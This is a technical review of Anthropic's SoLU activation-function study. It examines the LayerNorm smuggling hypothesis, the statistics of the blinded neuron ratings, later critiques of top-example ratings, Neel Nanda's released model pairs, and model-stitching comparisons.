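Elhage and colleagues looked for direct signs of smuggling by comparing neurons before and after the LayerNorm. They collected examples across each neuron's whole range of activation, not only the snippets on which it fired most strongly. For neurons that seemed to have a clear meaning, they had a strong impression that many more examples did not fit that meaning after the LayerNorm than before it. The difference was greatest where the neuron fired weakly.

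Elhage and colleagues checked this more carefully for one neuron, which seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", especially when describing body parts. One of them sorted about a thousand examples from before and after the LayerNorm by whether they fitted this description. At low activations, unrelated examples were much more common after the LayerNorm. The person sorting knew which side each example came from, and the researchers warn that this could have biased the results, although they thought the effect too striking to be an illusion.

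I would put more weight on a repeat with many randomly chosen neurons and raters who did not know where each example came from.

 

Even a clean repeat of the test would leave a gap in the argument, because LayerNorm changes the order of a neuron's examples whether or not the model uses the result. Suppose SoLU gives a neuron a value of 0.05 at a token where another neuron has a value of 4. LayerNorm turns the 0.05 into about 0.7. At a second token, with the spread-out pattern above, it turns a value of only 0.0005 into 1. The second token ranks far below the first before LayerNorm and above it afterwards. Weak, unrelated activity would move up the ranking like this even if it were only noise. The test supports the claim that LayerNorm enlarges unrelated activity, but not the claim that the model needs this activity to predict well.

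If the further claim is true, a researcher who looked only at activations before the LayerNorm could miss the hidden features and wrongly conclude that the list of features was complete. Elhage and colleagues suspect that these hidden features are essential to the loss and harder to study than those of an ordinary model. They still regard SoLU as an improvement, since it let them understand many features they could not understand before.

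A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* argued that a model which only looks interpretable is more dangerous than one that plainly is not. The commenter worried that selecting for interpretable models that perform as well as ordinary ones may favour those that do their real computation where the method cannot detect it. According to the post, SoLU is more promising if the features that get their own neurons are the most common or important ones, but the algebra does not show whether they are.

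### The 2023 hackathon study

The only other direct test comes from a hackathon. In *Preliminary Steps Toward Investigating the “Smearing” Hypothesis for Layer Normalizing*, Bagiński, Xiang and colleagues (2023) examined a one-layer SoLU model released by Neel Nanda, a co-author of the SoLU paper, using experiments he had suggested. In a one-layer model, the MLP layer affects the predictions only directly, so each neuron's contribution is easier to measure.

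Bagiński and colleagues first examined the LayerNorm's scale factor, 1/s, which is large when SoLU's outputs are small and spread out. It grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, both in sentences written by ChatGPT and in prompts that repeated the word "ice". In strings of random words, it peaked at around 15 tokens and fell steadily beyond 25. They could not explain the difference. These results provide little evidence about the smuggling hypothesis, which concerns whether any neuron dominates at a given token, because prompt length does not control that.

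Next they looked for neurons with low activations and a large influence on the predictions. At each position they took the 10 per cent of activations that were smallest before the LayerNorm, deleted the corresponding values after it, and recorded the change in loss. They plotted activation against change in loss and found no separate group of weak but influential neurons. They also found none when they repeated the procedure with all the activations.

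This is evidence against features being smuggled through a few weak neurons, but the hypothesis is that they are spread over many. If Bagiński and colleagues deleted the values one at a time, as their plots suggest, each deletion would have left such a feature almost intact, as deleting one neuron does in the example with 3,072. Deleting all the weak activations at a position together would be a better test.

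They also searched for positions where the MLP layer mattered to the loss although no neuron stood out, and checked whether LayerNorm enlarged activations there more than at random positions. They found no difference, but they compared positions by the ratio of the mean activation after the LayerNorm to the mean before it. LayerNorm sets the mean to zero before it applies the learned scale and shift, so this ratio is a poor measure of how much a vector has grown. Comparing standard deviations would have been more informative.

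The last experiment measured the MLP layer's total direct contribution to the scores of different tokens. The aim was to find tokens with a large total contribution but no large contribution from any single neuron, which is close to what smuggling would produce. Bagiński and colleagues show the distribution of total contributions but do not identify any such tokens.

They found no compelling evidence for the hypothesis and considered the question unresolved. They warned that they had written the paper quickly, that the code might have bugs, and that nobody had carefully checked the results. They also left open whether the deletion experiments contained evidence of smuggling that they had missed. Given the weaknesses of the measurements, the study should barely change anyone's estimate of whether smuggling happens.

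### Recovered performance as evidence for superposition

Performance fell when SoLU discouraged superposition and recovered when the extra LayerNorm made superposition possible again. Elhage and colleagues treat this as circumstantial evidence about neural networks in general, and call it the first real evidence for preferring superposition over other explanations of polysemantic neurons.

The argument is partly convincing. If a model had no more features than neurons and its neurons were polysemantic only by accident, each feature could have its own neuron, and training with SoLU would push the model toward that arrangement. Once the model reached it, bare SoLU should raise the loss only slightly. A lasting penalty suggests either that the model had more features than neurons or that training failed to reach the better arrangement.

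The second possibility is again an optimisation problem, which the published results cannot rule out. SoLU shrinks activations as well as discouraging superposition, and LayerNorm restores their size as well as making superposition possible. Under both accounts, performance should fall with SoLU and recover with the extra LayerNorm. The penalty is greater for larger models, which fits the optimisation account at least as well as the superposition account. Superposition gives no clear prediction about model size, because larger models have more neurons but may also represent more features.

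The recovery is therefore weak evidence for superposition in language models.

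## Blinded neuron ratings from one layer to 64

The value of SoLU depends on how many more neurons a person can understand in a SoLU model than in a GELU model. Elhage and colleagues tested this by rating 660 neurons without knowing which model each came from.

### One or two minutes per neuron

Establishing what a neuron responds to can take a lot of work. In the earlier Circuits thread, researchers devoted two papers and seven lines of evidence to a handful of neurons that detect curves in images. Elhage and colleagues could not do that for hundreds of neurons, so they asked only whether a neuron suggested a plausible interpretation to someone who looked at it for a minute or two.

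For each neuron, the rater saw a set of text snippets, typically 20, containing tokens on which the neuron fired strongly. Each snippet was a few paragraphs long, with shades of red marking the size of each activation. The rater marked the neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80 per cent of the strongest firings. The rule could be as narrow as the word "apple" or as broad as any phrase about music.

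Three of the paper's authors rated the neurons, presumably Nelson Elhage, Tristan Hume and Dario Amodei, whom the paper credits with the quantitative analysis. At each model size (1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers), they rated 60 random neurons from the SoLU model and 60 from its GELU baseline. All the SoLU models had the extra LayerNorm, and the raters saw activations from before it. They also rated 60 neurons from a 16-layer model with the LayerNorm but no SoLU. Rating all 660 neurons at one to two minutes each would take 11 to 22 hours.

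A rater judging this quickly may accept a pattern that closer study would disprove, or miss a simple rule that takes more than two minutes to spot. Elhage and colleagues expected the ratings to correlate with the results of a longer investigation. They also argued that being easy to interpret is useful in itself, because nobody can write two papers about every neuron in a large model.

### Ratings by model size

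In models with 1 to 40 layers, the raters found about 35 per cent of GELU neurons and 60 per cent of SoLU neurons interpretable. At 64 layers, or about 50 billion parameters, the shares were 33 per cent for GELU and 42 per cent for SoLU.

With 60 neurons per model, these percentages represent small counts. A typical pair of smaller models had about 21 interpretable GELU neurons and 36 interpretable SoLU neurons. At 64 layers the counts were about 20 and 25, so SoLU's advantage had shrunk to about five neurons.

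If each neuron counts as an independent yes-or-no result, the standard error of the gap between two shares p and q, each from n neurons, is

√(p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n)

For 35 and 60 per cent with 60 neurons each, the standard error of the gap is 8.8 percentage points. A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the gap, which gives 25 ± 17 points. The table shows the same calculation for the other comparisons.

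| Comparison | Estimate (points) | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| SoLU's gain at one size from 1 to 40 layers | 25 | 8 to 42 |
| SoLU's gain over all four of those sizes together | 25 | 16 to 34 |
| SoLU's gain at 64 layers | 9 | −8 to 26 |
| Fall in the gain, from the four smaller sizes to 64 layers | 16 | −3 to 35 |

The gain in the smaller models is hard to attribute to chance. Even the lower end of the combined interval, 16 points, would be a useful improvement.

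The result at 64 layers (50 billion parameters) is much less certain. Elhage and colleagues wrote that SoLU still gives a nonzero gain at this size, but the gain they measured is only about one standard error above zero. They also described a "sharp transition" around this size, after a very strong gain at 12 billion parameters. That transition isn't firmly established either, because if the true gain were about 22 points at every size, the 64-layer result would be about one and a half standard errors below that, which happens fairly often by chance.

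The evidence for a decline is somewhat better if one looks only at the SoLU models. The share of their neurons rated interpretable fell from 60 to 42 per cent, a drop of 18 points with an interval of 4 to 32. But this comparison assumes that the raters applied the same standard to every model size, an assumption the matched GELU models were included to avoid. It also singles out one of the five sizes after the results were known. A real decline seems more likely than not, but its magnitude is very uncertain.

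The raters would have needed to rate about 450 neurons from each of the two 64-layer models to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gain of 9 points. That would have taken 15 to 30 hours, a small expense compared with training a model with 50 billion parameters.

The real uncertainty is larger than these intervals suggest. They account for the random sampling of neurons, but there was apparently only one SoLU model and one baseline at each size, and a second training run might have produced a different share. Ratings by the same person are also not fully independent. In the 64-layer model, 60 neurons is less than one per layer, so the sample cannot show whether SoLU stopped helping at all depths or only at some. Elhage and colleagues had the impression that SoLU made an especially big difference in early layers, where they had made almost no progress with ordinary models.

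### The model with a LayerNorm but no SoLU

The 16-layer model with only the LayerNorm scored about halfway between the other two models of its size. Elhage and colleagues concluded that the LayerNorm alone may provide some, but not all, of the benefit.

A sample of 60 neurons is too small to show how much of the gain comes from the LayerNorm. The midpoint between 35 and 60 per cent is about 47 per cent, and with 60 neurons the interval around it runs from roughly 35 to 60 per cent, so the LayerNorm could account for none of the gain or nearly all of it. If it accounts for much, the softmax contributes less, and adding a LayerNorm to an ordinary GELU model would be a simpler way to get more readable neurons.

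The study also had no ratings for bare SoLU. Elhage and colleagues said that bare SoLU seemed to make neurons much more interpretable in preliminary experiments, but they gave no figures. Ratings would have shown whether adding the LayerNorm, which recovered the performance lost with SoLU alone, also made neurons less interpretable.

### The strict rater and the red shading

One of the three raters saw a much larger effect than the others. This rater accepted about 20 per cent of baseline neurons and 60 per cent of SoLU neurons, while the other two accepted about 40 and 60 per cent respectively. After unblinding, the raters discussed this and got the sense that the first rater had applied a stricter standard, and in particular was less willing to ignore small activations.

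Oddly, a stricter standard halved the number of GELU neurons that passed but did not reduce the number of SoLU neurons that did. Elhage and colleagues suggest that SoLU's advantage may be larger under a stricter definition of interpretability, though they hesitate to draw a strong inference.

Another possibility is that SoLU changes how the snippets look. Suppose a neuron in a layer of 3,072 has an input of 8 at one token and 4 at another, and all the other neurons have inputs of 0. GELU outputs 8 and 4, so if the shading is proportional to activation, the second token is half as red as the first. SoLU outputs 3.94 and 0.07, so the second token is almost white. If the first token fits the rater's theory and the second does not, the GELU neuron looks messy and the SoLU neuron looks clean, although their inputs are the same. A rater who counts pale shading against a neuron would then reject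 many more GELU neurons but hardly any more SoLU neurons, which matches the data.

The difference in shading is partly real, since a small value has little effect in a bare SoLU model. But the models in this study had the extra LayerNorm, and the raters never saw the small values that it enlarged again. Sparse shading could also have weakened the blinding, because authors who had spent a lot of time looking at SoLU neurons might have recognised them.

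One could check how much the shading matters by showing raters the inputs to the activation function in both models, or by passing the GELU neurons' values through a similarly steep function before colouring the text. The LayerNorm-only model hints that shading is not the only factor. It used GELU, which shrinks weak activations less steeply, and still scored above the baseline, though by a margin well within chance.

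### Two explanations for the smaller gain at 64 layers

Elhage and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the decline, if it is real. Neurons in larger models may still be interpretable but represent more sophisticated concepts that raters less often recognise in one or two minutes. Alternatively, something about very deep models or the way they train may weaken SoLU's effect on the neurons.

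The researchers had the impression that the 64-layer model did represent sophisticated concepts, which favours them as an explanation. They also saw neurons "split" as SoLU models grew. A small model might have one neuron for hexadecimal text, and a larger model might have separate neurons for particular hexadecimal characters, such as 3. The middle layers of the larger models had neurons for quite abstract properties, including one that fired on numbers only when the numbers were counts of people. A rater could easily think that this neuron fired on some numbers and not others for no reason.

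Work on automated explanations found a similar pattern. In an OpenAI project, GPT-4 described the neurons of GPT-2. A language model then used each description to predict the neuron's activations, and the description's score depended on how well the predictions matched. According to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, a summary of this work, the scores fell steeply as the explained model grew. Neurons with subtler meanings or with more unrelated meanings would explain the drop equally well.

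The GELU baseline is evidence against this explanation. If larger models had concepts that were harder to recognise, the raters should also have understood fewer of the baseline's neurons, but the share they understood barely changed, from about 35 to 33 per cent. Perhaps the interpretable GELU neurons mostly represent simple concepts at every model size, while the additional interpretable neurons in SoLU models represent subtler ones. A sample of 60 could also miss a 10-point fall in the baseline's true share.

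Giving raters 20 minutes per neuron, for a few dozen neurons from each 64-layer model, would help separate the two explanations. If the concepts are just harder to spot, the SoLU model's share should rise back towards 60 per cent. If SoLU has stopped lining features up with neurons, the extra time should not raise its share more than the baseline's.

Elhage and colleagues saw the result as a reason to test interpretability ideas on the largest models available, and said it was uncertain whether SoLU would keep helping in larger models. Nobody seems to have since published a SoLU result for a model above 50 billion parameters.

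### The authors' later caveat

After publication, Elhage and colleagues added a note to the paper saying they had become more pessimistic about their measure. Top dataset examples, the snippets on which a neuron fires most strongly, show only whether the neuron has a single meaning when it fires strongly. The researchers had hoped that such neurons would usually have a single meaning at all levels of activation, but further experiments made them doubt it, at least for models whose design or training favours a single meaning at strong activations. They now think the measure is probably a poor guide for experiments on architecture.

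Training with SoLU rewards the model for having a clean set of strong activations, and the raters judged neurons by their strong activations. Training with GELU does not reward this, so a clean set of top examples may be better evidence of a single meaning in a GELU neuron than in a SoLU neuron. The 25-point gap would then overestimate SoLU's effect on neurons as a whole.

The note refers readers to a later Anthropic paper, *Towards Monosemanticity*, in which Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tried to fix the problem. They studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and the activation function ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. They trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break the neurons' activations down into a larger number of features, each with its own direction, and then compared the features with the neurons.

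One of the features that Bricken and colleagues studied responds to Arabic script. Arabic text made up 98 per cent of the tokens on which the feature's activation was above 5, but 25 per cent of those on which it was barely active. Someone who saw only the top examples would have thought that it responded almost only to Arabic. Bricken and colleagues report that many neurons with several meanings also seem to have just one until someone examines their weaker activations.

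For their own ratings, they divided each unit's activation range into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from all of them. One author, who did not know whether a unit was a feature or a neuron, scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The score reflected how confident the rater was in an explanation, how specific it was, and whether it matched both the activations and the unit's effect on the model's predictions. They considered anything that scored above 8 quite interpretable. The median feature interval scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

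A median of 0 only requires that at least half of the neurons made no sense, which is consistent with the earlier finding that 35 per cent of GELU neurons were interpretable. But Bricken and colleagues used a much harder test and did not apply it to SoLU neurons, so we don't know how much of SoLU's gain would remain under it.

Elhage and colleagues had some evidence beyond the top examples. In their one-layer SoLU model, they could calculate which tokens a neuron makes more likely. A neuron that appeared to fire on base64 text raised the probability of the mixed-case fragments found in base64 and lowered that of common English words. A match like this makes it unlikely that the rater imagined the pattern, but the neuron could still also fire weakly on something else. The researchers made these calculations for selected neurons, outside the blinded study.

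### Missing negative examples

The original paper acknowledged another weakness. Raters saw only snippets in which a neuron fired. Outside those snippets, they couldn't check whether the neuron stayed silent on text that fit their theory, so they could mistake a neuron that responds only to jazz for one that responds to music in general.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) show in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that this kind of rating measures the share of strongly activating inputs that fit a description. That share can only stay the same or rise as the description gets broader. In their example, a neuron fires on pictures of dogs and cats but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. "Pet" and "animal" both get a perfect score, because every picture that activates the neuron fits both descriptions. Another measure takes the number of inputs that both fit the description and activate the neuron,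 and divides it by the number that do at least one of these. It gives 1 for "pet" and 0.5 for "animal".

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures and found that only five reliably gave lower scores to descriptions they had deliberately made too broad or too narrow. Rating the top examples was not one of the five. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) makes the same criticism of rating top examples and adds that this method ignores lower activations. The paper instead measures how well a description correlates with a neuron's activation over all inputs.

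The lack of negative examples probably inflated the scores of both SoLU and GELU neurons, since both kinds could pass with a description that was too broad. There is no obvious reason for this to favour SoLU. Neglecting weak activations is a more serious problem for the comparison, because the two functions differ most there.

### The interpretability illusion

Top examples can also mislead when they come from too narrow a range of text. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, an earlier language model from Google. When they used questions from Quora, the sentences that most activated its neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. When they used Wikipedia, the top sentences described events and began with dates. When they used novels, the top sentences were about people taking objects out of bags and pockets. Anyone who used only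 one of these collections would have formed a clear but wrong theory of the neuron.

The researchers then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set contained top examples or random sentences. Two people judged each set. Both found a pattern for 80 per cent of the neurons, but also for 82 per cent of random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all the neurons. Both found one in 14 per cent of the random sets of sentences. Across four collections of text, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

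Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for the illusion. First, each collection covers only a small part of what people write, and its sentences occupy their own region of the model's activation space. Second, similar sentences lie close together within a region, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Third, people differ in how readily they see patterns. One annotator found 0.56 patterns per direction and another found 1.6. The SoLU raters' disagreement about baseline neurons, 20 against 40 per cent, may be a milder example of this difference between people.

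The BERT result does not apply directly to MLP neurons, although Elhage and colleagues cite it as a warning about them. Bolukbasi and colleagues studied coordinates of the model's final output, which is one vector per sentence. No activation function acts on those coordinates separately, so there is less reason to expect each one to have its own meaning, and it is not very surprising that random directions did as well as the coordinates. Their criterion was also looser, since a pattern needed only three of the ten sentences, whereas the SoLU raters required 80 per cent of the strongest firings and rejected about two-thirds of the GELU neurons.

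Still, the random directions were a valuable control that the SoLU study lacked. Raters could have judged random mixtures of neurons from each MLP layer alongside the real neurons. If SoLU works by aligning features with neurons, SoLU neurons should beat random directions in their own layer by a wider margin than GELU neurons do. If random directions in SoLU models had also scored well above those in GELU models, the higher ratings of SoLU neurons would have had some other cause.

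## Released SoLU models and the missing repeat of the neuron comparison

After leaving Anthropic, Neel Nanda trained four matched pairs of SoLU and GELU models and made them public, along with larger SoLU models. He also proposed, as an open problem, repeating the neuron ratings. Nobody seems to have published a repeat.

### The released models

Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* describes 12 small models with one to four layers. Each depth has a GELU model, a SoLU model and a model with no MLP layers. Judging by the parameter counts, each MLP layer has 2,048 neurons. All 12 trained on 22 billion tokens, 80 per cent from C4, a collection of web text, and 20 per cent from Python code. Models of the same depth started from the same random weights and trained on the data in the same order.

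The larger models all use SoLU, and Nanda lists no GELU counterpart for any of them. The largest are about the size of OpenAI's GPT-2 Medium.

| Models | Layers | Parameters, without the vocabulary | Training text | GELU twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small models | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3 to 13 million | 22 billion tokens of C4 and Python | Yes |
| Larger SoLU models | 6, 8, 10, 12 | 40 to 340 million | 30 billion tokens of the same mixture | No |
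| Older SoLU models | 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 | 13 to 340 million | 15 billion tokens of the Pile, a varied public collection | No |

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, a later paper that joined halves of the three- and four-layer models, contradicts Nanda's account by stating that the pairs were trained on the Pile. Nanda's account is more likely to be right, because his Pile series contains no GELU models and no three-layer model.

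The released SoLU models include the extra LayerNorm. They therefore cannot show how bare SoLU affects either the loss or the neurons.

### No published losses for the pairs

The final losses of all four pairs appear to be unpublished. Nanda's glossary gives none. His download page for the one-layer SoLU model, *SoLU_1L512W_C4_Code*, has no description of the model, although it shows about 23,000 downloads in a month. The page for the 10-layer model, *SoLU_10L1280W_C4_Code*, has the initial and final weights, training checkpoints and the optimiser state, but no record of the loss.

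Anyone could easily fill this gap by running both models of a pair on the same held-out text. The text should resemble the training mixture, because a model's loss on unfamiliar text also depends on how well it generalises. This would give a single comparison at each of four small sizes. Sharing the starting weights and the order of the text removes some of the random variation between two runs, but the different activation functions soon make the models' weights differ, so a difference in loss of 0.01 nats in one pair would still mean little.

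### Uses and limits of the matched pairs

The pairs suit a repeat of the ratings because little besides the activation function and its LayerNorm could explain a difference between them. They also help with blinding, because both models in a pair learned from the same text. The examples that activate their neurons most strongly should therefore cover similar material, so a rater could not tell the models apart by subject. Each model has about 200 checkpoints, which would let researchers see whether SoLU's advantage appears early in training or only near the end.

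Although the GELU and SoLU models start from identical weights, the fortieth neuron of a GELU layer may end up with a completely different role from the fortieth neuron of the same layer in the SoLU model. Nanda also listed this as something to investigate. If the neurons do correspond, raters could compare them one by one, and a smaller sample might be enough. Until someone has checked, a repeat should treat the two models' neurons as separate random samples.

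The pairs are much too small to test whether SoLU's benefit fades at 64 layers. The largest released pair has four layers and 13 million parameters, while the 64-layer model has 50 billion, about 4,000 times as many. Even the 12-layer SoLU model is about 150 times smaller than the 64-layer model, and it has no GELU twin. The evidence for the original result was already strongest in small models, so a failure to repeat it on the pairs would be more informative than a success.

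### An open problem since the models' release

Nanda included the comparison in a list of open problems meant partly for newcomers to the field. He asked whether others could reproduce the finding that SoLU does better, and what share of neurons in each model have a consistent pattern in their top examples. He recommended starting with the matched pairs and rated the problem among the easier ones.

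The next problem on the list was to find a more robust measure and see whether different measures agree. Nanda thought the 2022 ratings were much better evidence that neurons respond strongly to a feature than that they respond to nothing else. He also suggested collecting a neuron's top examples separately from web text and Python code, to find neurons that appear to have one meaning in web text and a different one in code. A repeat of the neuron comparison could include this check with little extra work.

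Nanda's website Neuroscope already provides some of the material needed to repeat the comparison. For each neuron in several models, it shows the 20 text snippets that activate the neuron most strongly, the same number the original raters typically saw.

Several hackathon and student projects have studied SoLU, but none found so far rated neurons from a SoLU model against neurons from a GELU model. *The Start of Investigating a 1-Layer SoLU Model*, a hackathon entry by jakub151, describes a behaviour that a small SoLU model gets right and a few cases where it fails. The 2023 hackathon study of the smuggling hypothesis examined the LayerNorm's effect within a single SoLU model.

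Two other projects compared SoLU with GELU, but in networks that do not process language. In *The Effect of Activation Functions On Superposition in Toy Models*, Lad and Kostolansky (2023) trained small networks to compress a list of 10 numbers into 5 and then reconstruct it. Each number was an artificial feature, and the researchers varied how often the features were present. With GELU, at most two features generally shared a dimension, and one of them dominated. With SoLU, all the features were in superposition to some degree, however rare they were. Lad and Kostolansky suggested that GELU might be more interpretable than SoLU, the opposite of the 2022 result.

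This is not a failed replication, because the activation function was in a different place. The networks computed

x′ = f(WᵀWx + b)

where x is the input, Wx is the compressed version, x′ is the reconstruction and f is the activation function. SoLU therefore acted on the 10 reconstructed numbers and not on the 5 compressed ones, so it put no direct pressure on features to line up with the compressed dimensions.

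Using SoLU for the output may even have encouraged mixing, though this explanation is untested. If only one feature is present, with a value of 0.5, and the other nine inputs to SoLU are 0, that feature's input must be about 1.5 for SoLU to return 0.5. If all 10 features are present at 0.5, each input must be 5, because SoLU then multiplies each input by only a tenth. A network can supply the extra input by having each feature raise the inputs for the others, which looks like superposition in the weights.

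*Minor interpretability exploration #2*, a personal project, tested 26 activation functions in the same kind of network, without LayerNorm. SoLU produced more superposition than ReLU when features were common and less when they were rare, although many weak overlaps remained. The author took this as a sign that SoLU works as intended. Lad and Kostolansky also saw the weak overlaps, so the two projects disagree mainly about how much the overlaps matter. Neither result is much evidence about neurons in the MLP layers of a language model.

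In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2. OpenAI also experimented with activation functions, including a sparse one, and reported that training models with different activation functions improved the explanation scores. This supports the general idea behind SoLU, that the choice of activation function can make neurons easier to explain, but it does not test SoLU itself.

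The lack of a repeat should not count against the 2022 result the way a failed replication would, meaning a study that rated neurons from matched models and found a clearly smaller gain than the original. There is no such study, and someone who tried the comparison at a hackathon may never have posted the outcome, whatever it was. Surveys still depend on the original measurement. In November 2026, for example, Barez and colleagues described SoLU as increasing the number of neurons with a single meaning and cited only the 2022 paper for its effects.

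### Neuron to Graph

The widest study of neurons in a released SoLU model is *Neuron to Graph*, which Alex Foote, Nanda and colleagues published in 2023. They described all 18,432 neurons of the six-layer model trained on the Pile, using an automatic method that took about 48 hours on a single GPU.

For each neuron, the method takes the 20 snippets from Neuroscope, builds a description from half of them and keeps the other half for testing. It first finds the token in each snippet on which the neuron fires most strongly. It then adds the preceding tokens one at a time until the activation reaches half of its value in the full snippet, and discards everything earlier.

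Next, the method replaces each remaining token with a blank and measures how far the activation falls. If the activation falls from 4 to 1, the token's importance is 1 − 1/4, or 0.75. A small language model, DistilBERT, then proposes substitutes for the important tokens, and the method keeps those that preserve at least half the activation. Finally, it merges the results into a graph that shows which tokens the neuron fires on and what context each one requires.

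The graph can predict where the neuron will fire in the other 10 snippets. Foote and colleagues counted a neuron as firing when its activation was above half of its maximum. Precision is the share of predicted firings that were real, and recall is the share of real firings that the graph predicted. The F1 score combines the two and is 1 for perfect predictions. For comparison, the researchers tested a lookup table that stores how strongly the neuron fired on each token, regardless of context.

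| Layer | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 of the lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

The graphs scored higher than the lookup table in every layer, but their scores fell by almost half from the first layer to the last. Foote and colleagues attribute the fall to more abstract neurons in later layers, which respond to a wider range of tokens and need more context. The method matches exact tokens, so it cannot recognise a new word that expresses the same idea.

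Foote and colleagues tested no GELU model, so their scores cannot show whether SoLU made the neurons easier to describe. They thought their method might work less well on ordinary transformers, where more neurons have several meanings. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, states that the method works only for SoLU models, but Foote and colleagues wrote that it also applies to models with more common activation functions.

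Running the method on the matched pairs would take little compute, but a higher F1 score for SoLU would not be enough to confirm the original result. The method can predict a neuron well even if the neuron has several meanings, and a neuron that responds to one abstract idea may score badly. One neuron's graph had three unconnected parts, one each for a Dutch, an English and a Swedish phrase. Counting the unconnected parts of each graph would be a more direct test of whether a neuron has one meaning, provided that someone checked whether the parts really were unrelated.

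The scores also share a weakness with the 2022 ratings. All the test snippets are among the 20 that activate the neuron most strongly, so the scores do not measure how often a graph would wrongly predict firing in ordinary text. Activations below half of the maximum count as not firing.

### How many neurons a repeat would need

The number of neurons to rate depends on the size of the gain that the study should be able to detect. Suppose that the true shares of interpretable neurons are p in the GELU model and q in the SoLU model. For an 80 per cent chance of finding a difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each model needs about

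n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

neurons. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance, which statisticians call power. For shares of 35 and 60 per cent, the formula gives

n = 7.84 · (0.2275 + 0.24) / 0.0625 ≈ 59

Halving the gap between the shares roughly quadruples the sample needed, because the sample size varies with the inverse square of the gap. The rating times below assume one rater who spends one to two minutes on each neuron, as in 2022.

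| GELU share | SoLU share | Neurons per model | Time to rate both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 60% | about 60 | 2 to 4 hours |
| 35% | 51% | about 150 | 5 to 10 hours |
| 33% | 42% | about 450 | 15 to 30 hours |

The original sample of 60 neurons per model was therefore just large enough to detect a gain of 25 points. The measured gain at 64 layers was 9 points, and a sample of 60 gave only about an 18 per cent chance of detecting a true gain of that size.

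For the small pairs, 150 neurons per model would be a better target than 60. The middle row assumes a gain of 16 points, the lower end of the 95 per cent interval for the four smaller sizes in the 2022 study. This is a cautious figure, because first measurements of an effect are often too high. With the larger sample, a negative result could also rule out a gain of 16 points at that model size. If the raters found 35 per cent of neurons interpretable in both models, the interval around the difference would extend only about 11 points either side of zero.

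Using all four pairs would also help, because the shares may vary between training runs. If SoLU made no difference and each pair were equally likely to favour either function, SoLU would have only a 1 in 16 chance of coming out ahead in all four.

Testing larger models would require new training. Nanda published the initial weights of his 10-layer SoLU model, so someone could train a GELU version from the same weights. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, this would take about four days on one GPU that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second. A comparison at 64 layers and 400 billion tokens, as in Anthropic's earlier series, would require training two models, and each would take about 40 years on the same GPU.

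## Tests by other groups: joined language models and image classifiers

Two research groups outside Anthropic have tested SoLU. One joined the halves of small SoLU and GELU language models, and the other added SoLU to image classifiers. Both measured how SoLU affects a network's performance and internal representations. Neither had people rate neurons, so their results are not evidence about whether SoLU makes neurons easier to understand.

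### How model stitching works

Model stitching compares what two trained networks represent partway through their computation. A researcher takes the early layers of network f and the late layers of network g, and connects them with a simple map s. Training adjusts only s, while both halves stay fixed. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, define the stitching penalty as

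penalty = minₛ L(g₂ ∘ s ∘ f₁) − L(g)

where L is the loss, f₁ is the early half of f, g₂ is the late half of g, and g₂ ∘ s ∘ f₁ means applying f₁ first, then s, then g₂. A penalty of zero means that g's late layers can use f's representation as well as their own.

The map is usually linear, or affine (a matrix plus a constant vector), because a more powerful map could learn to do the missing computation itself. To check for this, Bansal and colleagues joined the early layers of an untrained network to the late layers of a trained one. The penalty was high, especially when the untrained part was large.

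The penalty can depend on which network supplies the early layers. Suppose f's early layers represent three independent features and g's represent only two of them. A linear map can discard the third feature for g's late layers, but it cannot recreate it for f's. Bansal and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in image classifiers of different widths. Early layers from a wide network improved a narrow one, but the reverse did not work. Centered kernel alignment, a common measure of similarity between representations, is symmetric, so it cannot detect this difference.

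### SoLU and GELU models joined together

In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues used stitching to study SoLU in two of Nanda's matched pairs, one with three layers (9.4 million parameters) and one with four (13 million). They cut the models in the residual stream, the vector at each token position to which every attention and MLP layer adds its output.

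The map was affine, with an additional LayerNorm. Brown and colleagues trained it for 2,000 steps to predict the next token on the validation part of the Pile, and measured the stitched model's loss on the same data. The residual stream has 512 entries, as indicated by the four-layer model's name, *SoLU_4L512W_C4_Code*, so the affine map has about 263,000 weights, or 2 per cent of the larger models' parameters. Fitting and testing on the same text probably lowers all the losses slightly, but there is no obvious reason for it to favour one direction.

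Feeding SoLU representations into a GELU model gave a higher loss than feeding GELU representations into a SoLU model, at every layer tested in both pairs.

Brown and colleagues also stitched each model to itself. In principle, the map could then leave the vector unchanged and incur no penalty, so any penalty would come from difficulty in training the map. The LayerNorm complicates this, because it discards each vector's length, which the map may not have been able to restore. The SoLU model did better than the GELU model in this control, which suggests that SoLU models are easier to stitch. Both mixed combinations did worse than the GELU model stitched to itself, so Brown and colleagues concluded that training difficulty could not be the only cause of the penalties.

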